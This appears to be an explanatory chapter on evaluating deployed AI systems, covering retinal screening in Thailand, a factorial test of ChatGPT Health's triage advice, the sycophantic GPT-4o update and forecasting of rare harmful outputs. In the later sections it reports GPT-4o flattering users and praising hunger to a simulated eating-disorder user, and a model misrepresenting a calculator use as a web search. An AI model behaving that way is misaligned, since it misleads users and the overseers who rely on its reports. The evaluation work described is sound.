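Google's retinal system had done well on outside data before it reached the Thai clinics. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, and was slightly more likely to refer someone unnecessarily. But all the photographs were clear enough to grade, so the test could not measure how often the system would give no reading.

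*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's use at 11 clinics in two Thai provinces. The researchers watched screening sessions and interviewed nurses. Nurses had previously sent photographs to specialists and could wait weeks for an answer. The new system could give one during the visit, but in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade.

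Lighting was one cause. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera capture more of the retina, but most of the clinics had no separate screening room that staff could darken. Google had reasonably set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong readings, but some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought they could read themselves.

The system also depended on the internet, because nurses had to upload each photograph for analysis. On slow connections, some photographs took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At that speed, uploading one photograph per eye for 200 patients, one at a time, would take about 7 to 10 hours. At one clinic, a two-hour internet outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

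Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for fear of sending them on needless trips. Google later changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected photographs with the patient's records.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who checked its readings, and both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. The referral burden was still considerable, with about 32% of patients referred for suspected disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight.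 The 2019 test had therefore been a fair guide to the accuracy of the readings, but it had not shown how many patients would get a reading.

### Designing a stress test from the conditions of use

A developer can turn hazards like these into a domain-specific stress test. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose starting with a specification, which is a written list of the conditions under which a model must keep working. Each entry should pair something that degrades the input with the performance measure that must not worsen. Their example specification, for a program that writes reports on MRI scans, includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults, and requests that come with the wrong kind of image.

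Xian and colleagues prefer realistic hazards to the distance limits of adversarial testing, because a change within such a limit may never occur in a hospital. They also examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. About 31% had no robustness tests. The most common evidence of robustness, for 33%, was consistent performance across several datasets. This evidence is weak because nobody knows how those datasets differ. Only about 10% were tested on data from outside sites.

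To write a specification for the Thai clinics, a tester first lists the conditions of use. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) is a starting point, as it sorts 274 publications into eight kinds of robustness, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels and changes of population or site. A new camera, like the one in the earlier experiment with ten retinal models, would come under the last of these. The eight kinds concern data and models, so the tester would have to visit some clinics to learn about slow connections and long journeys.

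The tester then turns each condition into a requirement, builds inputs to test it and sets a pass mark. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Condition | Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with the lights on | At least 95% of patients get a reading | Nurses photograph 300 patients in ordinary clinic rooms | At most 8 patients without a reading |
| Slow connection | Screening keeps up with the queue | Staff send photographs for 200 patients at the slowest speed measured in the clinics | All results arrive within the working day |
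| Two-hour loss of connection | No patient loses a turn | Testers unplug the network during a session | Nurses photograph everyone, and the system reads the stored images later |
| Rejected photograph | Nobody travels only because of a blurred image | Testers submit 50 images that the system is known to reject | A specialist reviews all 50 within two days |

The limit of 8 in 300 allows for chance. If the true rejection rate were 5%, the system would have only a 3% chance of passing. If it were 2%, it would pass about 85% of the time. At the 21% rate from the Thai clinics, about 63 patients would get no reading. (Sixty photographs without a rejection would also support the 5% limit, by the rule of three, but a system with a true rate of 2% would fail that test about 70% of the time.)

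Developers could meet a limit on rejections alone by accepting photographs too dark to read. The specification therefore also needs an accuracy requirement for the same photographs, judged against a specialist's examination of each patient. Testing this requires more than 300 patients. If 30 of the 300 have the disease and the system catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

A specification could require that a sepsis alert be tested on recent records from the hospital that will use it, and that it flag at least half of all cases before the first treatment order, with no more than five flagged patients per case. According to Kamran and colleagues' results, the original Epic model would have missed both limits at Michigan.

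### What only observation on site can show

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of checks that would suit human medicine equally well. Developers first test the model on stored cases that were not used to build it. They then run it in "shadow mode", in which it analyses live data but its results stay in the laboratory. The next steps are a small live evaluation, comparative trials and continued monitoring.

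Google could have found the lighting and connection problems before the first live session by photographing volunteers in a lit room and slowing down the network. It would have needed to know what the clinics were like, which it could have learned from a short visit.

The nurses' reluctance to enrol patients was much harder to foresee. Finding it required watching nurses and patients make decisions with real consequences, as Beede and colleagues did. A silent run would not have exposed it, because no patient has to travel when the results stay in the laboratory.

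Live use is also needed to find out whether hospital staff start to ignore a sepsis alert that is usually wrong, and whether the alert speeds up treatment. The evidence on the original Epic model's benefits is conflicting. The Prisma study associated it with fewer deaths, but Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which sepsis patients got their antibiotics no sooner. Wong and colleagues did not measure the second version's effect on deaths.

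## A factorial test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Unlike a sepsis alert, which goes to a doctor or nurse who decides what to do, a health chatbot advises the patient directly, so there may be nobody to catch a mistake. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives health guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, researchers led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing that advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, report that in 52% of responses to emergencies, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. The test needed only written cases and a standard question, so OpenAI could have run it before the launch.

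### Sixteen copies of every case

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. This produced 60 vignettes, or short written cases. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels for each:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
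- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians on the team independently set the reference answers from published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a chance-corrected score of 0.90 out of 1. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one correct triage level, and the other half were borderline cases with two acceptable levels. Advice less urgent than the reference answer is under-triage, and more urgent advice is over-triage.

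The researchers then varied four details of each vignette: whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, reported a misleading comment from someone else (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and faced an obstacle to getting care (such as a lack of insurance or transport). Combining these details gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, so the 60 vignettes produced 960 responses.

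A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings. Each vignette serves as its own control, because its 16 copies describe the same illness. To measure the comment's effect, the researchers compare the eight copies that include it with the eight that don't. Both groups contain the same mix of race, sex and obstacles, so the effects of those details cancel out.

Each comparison also uses all 960 responses, 480 with one setting of the detail and 480 with the other. If the researchers had instead changed one detail at a time from a baseline patient, they would have had five conditions with 192 responses each, and each comparison would have used only 384 responses.

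A factorial experiment can also measure interactions. Suppose a chatbot sends 80% of patients to hospital when the message contains no added details, 70% when a friend has played down the symptoms, 75% when the patient has no insurance, and 40% when both apply. The interaction is the effect of the friend's comment on uninsured patients minus its effect on insured ones:

(40 − 75) − (70 − 80) = −25 percentage points

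Changing one detail at a time would miss an interaction like this, as it did for the interest rate and debt in the credit example. But the eight tests that Ramaswamy and colleagues planned in advance measured each of the four details separately, for its effect on under-triage in clear cases and on changes of advice in borderline ones, and none tested for an interaction.

### Results by level of urgency

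For the 30 clear vignettes, the study's supplement gives these results:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B, weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D, emergency | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes of urgency. Its errors on non-urgent cases were mostly harmless, since it usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. In borderline cases, 96% of its answers were acceptable, but it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time when both C and D were acceptable.

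Including test results cut over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95% to 34% but didn't help with emergencies. In one emergency scenario, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to hospital in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in only 11 of 16 when it also had the blood results. In some of the other five, it called the normal potassium and kidney results reassuring.

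### Two emergencies behind the 52%

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and those 64 came from only two scenarios:

| Under-triaged responses | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 64 emergency responses were to near-copies of just two cases, and the 52% under-triage rate averages 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. A 95% interval of about 39% to 64% would be valid only if the responses were independent cases drawn at random from emergencies. If the researchers had replaced the asthma attack with a stroke that ChatGPT Health always recognised, the overall rate would have been 5 of 64, or 8%. Two scenarios with such different results are too few to narrow down the under-triage rate for emergencies in general.

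During peer review, the researchers added textbook cases for four emergencies, namely stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health advised going to hospital in all 128 responses. If the responses were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2.3%. Four scenarios without a failure, even if drawn at random, would only put the share of textbook emergencies that it gets wrong below 53%. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the main test on 9 to 11 January and these runs on 27 January.

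The test succeeded as a search for failures. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times and had raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which ChatGPT Health described as an early sign of poor ventilation. It still advised waiting for an appointment, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. The results fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because it rests on one scenario that failed most of the time and one that failed occasionally.

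### Comments from friends and relatives

In borderline cases, the advice changed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses that included someone else's comment, and in 8 of 240 that didn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Calculated directly from the counts, the odds ratio is

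(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario. The simple ratio pools scenarios where the advice changes easily with others where it hardly ever does, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Both figures describe the same rise, from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses.

According to the paper's abstract, the advice shifted when family or friends minimised the symptoms, but according to its methods, some of the comments were false alarms. Of the 40 changes with or without a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (15 of 112 responses) than without one (20 of 112). The experiment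 therefore gives good evidence that such comments can change the advice, but little evidence that they made it more dangerous.

### Why no significant effect is not evidence of fairness

In the same clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. The 2.7-percentage-point difference between Black and white patients is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from about 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. A real difference of 2.7 points would mean 27,000 more under-triaged patients per million. A study would need about 2,900 independent responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

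The asthma vignette makes the comparison even less informative. It accounts for 28 of the 35 under-triaged responses, and ChatGPT Health gave nearly every asthma patient the same answer, so those answers could differ little by race. It never under-triaged most of the other vignettes. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, where the answers varied, it told four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients to wait. This three-response gap is as large as the gap in the whole analysis. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time, so it isn't good evidence of bias, but the test would be worth repeating with many similar cases.

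The prompts also mentioned race only for Black patients. The experiment therefore compared patients described as Black with patients whose race wasn't stated, and couldn't test what ChatGPT Health might infer from a name, dialect or address.

### An unreliable crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one scenario, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and mentioned a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. This is strong evidence of a fault, because the added results did not make the patient any safer.

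After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios. The banner was clearly unreliable, and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, meaning that the banner appeared more often for patients at lower risk, but the evidence for this is weak. By the supplement's counts, it appeared in 17% of responses (16 of 96) when the patient had mentioned a method and 20% (25 of 128) when they hadn't. The researchers also told the reviewer that they found no systematic relationship with severity.

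### Objections to the test

In the study's published peer-review file, one reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what real users write, and that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers answered that some people will consult it anyway, and that OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, covers emergency referrals. Another reviewer thought the model might hedge more if it could answer freely, and pointed out that the added details had mostly not affected the advice, so the 960 tests weren't really separate.

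The prompt was unlike an ordinary conversation because it required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Pulse, a British publication for GPs, the company said that the study didn't reflect typical use and that the model is continuously updated. A spokesperson also told CNBC that the tool is meant for continuing conversations in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*

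Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to test updated versions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably fare no better, because they give less complete information than the vignettes did.

### Repeating the test in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much the evaluation format affected triage results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

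They began with 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma attack. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for the asthma attack in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 0 and 25 runs, respectively. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. So the fixed options alone could cause some models to fail.

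The result was different when the researchers ran all 60 original vignettes, without the added comments and obstacles, through six models. The models gave acceptable answers 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 78.7% when they responded freely to the same facts written in a patient's style. The rate was highest, at 84.4%, when the facts were written in a patient's style but the models had to answer by choosing a letter.

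For the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with free answers, and 21% with a prompt written in a patient's style that still required a letter answer. Every under-triaged free answer told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no level for this, and the two language models that graded the answers scored it as C. Of the free answers, 60% made advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the patient was asked to check or report.

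These results undermine the 52% as a general figure for chatbots, but they don't show that the asthma failure was an artefact. Under the original prompt, the six models gave 12 answers in total to the asthma vignette without test results. Eight of those answers under-triaged the patient, and no answers to other vignettes did. The researchers also didn't test multi-turn conversations, so OpenAI's main objection remains unanswered.

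### Newer triage tests

Other researchers have since tested more emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small older model, on Japanese vignettes that included six urgent scenarios.

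The closest comparison for the asthma result is a respiratory benchmark, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which Xiao, Liao and colleagues published in November 2026. In July, they put 150 questions to three chatbots through their public websites. Two-thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries, and 50 described emergencies. The chatbots gave open-ended answers, which respiratory physicians graded without knowing which chatbot had written them.

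| Study | Distinct emergencies | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 2 | One of four levels | 52% |
| Harada | 6 | One of ten actions | 99.7% to 100% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 28 | One of four levels | 5.5% across 15 chatbots |
| Xiao and colleagues | 50 | Free text | ChatGPT-5.5 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16%, Grok 4.1 22% |

The table can't show whether chatbots have improved, because the illnesses, models and grading all differ. Harada also told the model to behave as a layperson, which may have made it less likely to recommend an ambulance. But Xiao and colleagues still found under-triage when newer models could answer in their own words. Fifty separate emergencies also give a more meaningful estimate than two, although the 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5's 8% still runs from about 2% to 19%.

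Weilnhammer and colleagues show how to allow for repeated cases. Of the 415 responses to emergencies they collected, 23 (5.5%) under-triaged the case. If the responses were independent, the interval around that rate would run from 3.3% to 7.7%. But 15 chatbots had answered the same vignettes, and the vignettes were related to each other. Once the researchers accounted for this, the interval ran from 1.8% to 15.9%.

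A low rate of under-triage can also come from sending too many people to hospital. In 763 of the 786 errors Weilnhammer and colleagues counted, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent, and they correctly placed only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

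Repeating a question doesn't show whether the answer is safe either. When Harada reduced the randomness in the model's answers, they became much more consistent, but the model still under-triaged every urgent case.

### When people use the chatbot

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the chatbot was told. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford left that to members of the public. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

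When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the group without an assigned model. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't use a correct suggestion from the model.

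The loss was much larger for naming the condition than for choosing what to do, partly because the models weren't very good at triage to begin with. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone who is really struggling to breathe may leave out more details or go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information. But the experiment shows that a model's score on complete vignettes can be a poor guide to what people will achieve with it.

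Developers could try to close this gap cheaply by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their results didn't predict where real people would fail. Simulated patients tend to describe their symptoms fully and accept good suggestions. The psychiatric test had a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the users' messages under instructions to include every fact needed for triage. The messages had a median length of 564 words.

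### Vignettes weighted by how common they are

Even a vignette that accurately reflects one patient doesn't show how many similar patients there are. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, address this with one year of triage assessments from Germany's medical on-call service, which people can reach by phone or online, and from shared reception desks at hospitals. They randomly sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments and grouped those with similar answers, which gave 514 groups covering 96.8% of the sample. For each group, they built one typical case and had a language model turn it into a vignette. Each vignette's weight is the number of assessments in its group.

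A tester can use the weights to turn results on vignettes into an estimated failure rate:

failure rate = total weight of the failed vignettes / total weight of all vignettes

Suppose a chatbot under-triages vignettes with a combined weight of 1,210. The 514 groups contain about 48,400 assessments, so its estimated under-triage rate is 2.5%. The remaining 1,600 assessments have no vignette. The rate for the whole sample would be 2.4% if the chatbot under-triaged none of these and 5.6% if it under-triaged all of them.

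The calculation assumes that a chatbot that passes or fails on the typical case does the same on the whole group. This assumption is risky for emergencies, where a single symptom can change the correct advice. Seidel and colleagues kept some small groups made up entirely of emergencies, which would otherwise have been lost. But 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms appear in none of the typical cases, and the researchers say medical experts still need to review the vignettes.

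The weights are also based on people who contacted a German on-call service, usually with problems they thought urgent but not life-threatening. ChatGPT Health's users may ask about different illnesses, and they describe their illnesses without a structured questionnaire. A developer could address both problems by calculating new weights from its own users' questions, then asking volunteers to describe a sample of the cases to the chatbot in their own words.

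## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the forecasting of rare chatbot behaviour

Before OpenAI releases a new version of a ChatGPT model to everyone, it tries the model on a small number of users and measures how they respond. In April 2025, users in such a trial seemed to like an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update but began withdrawing it four days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them to gain their approval.

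This failure was common enough that a small test could have found it. Other chatbot failures are so rare that no test of practical size is likely to reveal one, and researchers have begun to forecast them from near misses.

### What changed in the model

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May (2025). According to the second explanation, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

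In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

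The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Testing one change at a time can't detect such an interaction.

### Four checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
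|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
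| Small live trial (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

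A contrastive test would have taken little effort. For example, a tester could have submitted the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compared the model's assessments. Repeating this with 100 plans on both the old and new versions of GPT-4o would have shown whether the update had made the model more partial to the user.

The live trial was misleading because it judged the model partly by the kind of feedback that had just become a reward signal in training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. A larger trial would not have helped. If 60% of 2,000 users prefer the new version, the true share is probably between 58% and 62%, but that is still only the share who like the answers at the time. OpenAI similarly said in its first account that it had focused too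 much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI released the update despite the expert testers' unease because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out well. But the testers' impressions didn't really conflict with the numbers, since no number measured what the testers may have noticed. OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days to find out what felt wrong and write prompts to test it.

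The lack of a sycophancy test seems the most important of these causes. A clearly worse score would have given OpenAI a specific reason to doubt the trial and take the testers seriously.

### The rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

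OpenAI then said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the live trial looks good. Some releases would have an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers to give direct feedback, and update announcements would list known limitations.

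These rules directly address the missing test and the decision, but the plan for live trials is vaguer. OpenAI promised to improve the trials and said in its first account that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but a trial lasting a few days can't measure that. A trial could instead have independent graders check a sample of the conversations for sycophancy, so that users' approval isn't the only measure.

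### Near misses in a clean test

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each sent one query a week, a failure that affects one query in a million would occur about 500 times a week. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. By the rule of three, finding no failures in that test would only put the average failure rate below about 0.3%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one. A language model normally chooses each word at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same query can produce different answers. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular bad behaviour.

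These probabilities are often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always output the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer.

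Sampling 10,000 answers per query takes a lot of computation, but two other methods need less. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific bad answer directly from the model's word probabilities, which is fast but misses answers with the same content in different words. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they also used the method to estimate rates of sycophancy.

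### Extending the tail

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes the highest values easier to extrapolate. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

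The highest score among n queries should be close to Q, the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives the forecast for the riskiest query, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). (The paper prints the formula for Q with the sign of b reversed, but this version follows from its previous line.)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, provides the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws approaches one of three kinds of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which log S is nearly linear. Jones and colleagues assume that this one applies, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so their case depends mainly on whether the forecasts work.

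Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22. To keep the arithmetic short, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting ten, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41

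and p is about 0.017. The riskiest query in use should therefore produce the bad answer about 1.7% of the time, 170 times the figure for the riskiest query in the test.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. So p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to 10^(−2.67) and 10^(−1.78).

A developer may care more about whether any bad answer will appear. If each of the 100,000 queries gets one answer, adding up the forecast probabilities gives about a 10% chance of at least one bad answer. Most of that chance comes from queries other than the riskiest one, so a model can be likely to fail somewhere even when no single query is very risky.

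### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

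The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict behaviour over 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If 72% of them were off by no more than tenfold, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large could be small in absolute terms, but a developer could not rely on a single forecast.

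Most of these results also concern one particular sentence rather than every harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the test. The line in the worked example would reach a query that fails half the time at about 2.4 billion queries, 2.4 million times the size of the test. Nobody has checked a forecast that far beyond the test size, and doing so would be very expensive because it would mean simulating billions of real queries.

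### Queries that the test did not contain

The forecast also assumes that test queries resemble real ones. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 30% of the time, such as a request at the end of a very long conversation. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the developer would forecast a maximum failure probability of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, but about ten of those queries would have a failure probability of 30%.

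In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same pool. An upward curve in the tail can also make forecasts too low, without any unusual kind of query.

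A better formula can't solve this if common queries contain little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores fall on a line. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared forecast error to about a third for one small model. However, it can only straighten the tail for kinds of query that the developer has included in training.

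Angell and colleagues report that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. Test queries therefore have to match how people write as well as what they ask about.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test queries from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Three of them had already published work in December 2025 on tests from production conversations.

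The researchers removed identifying details from conversations with an earlier model, picked a user message at random and deleted everything after it. The new model wrote the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of replies showing each kind as the forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations.

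In 13 cases across three releases, the true rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7.

Forecasting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. In 11 of the 20 categories, replay did better than assuming that the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2, but it was no better on average. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the true rate was 35.2.

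The forecast for emotional reliance, the category closest to the GPT-4o problem, was also wrong. The predicted rate was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the true rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix.

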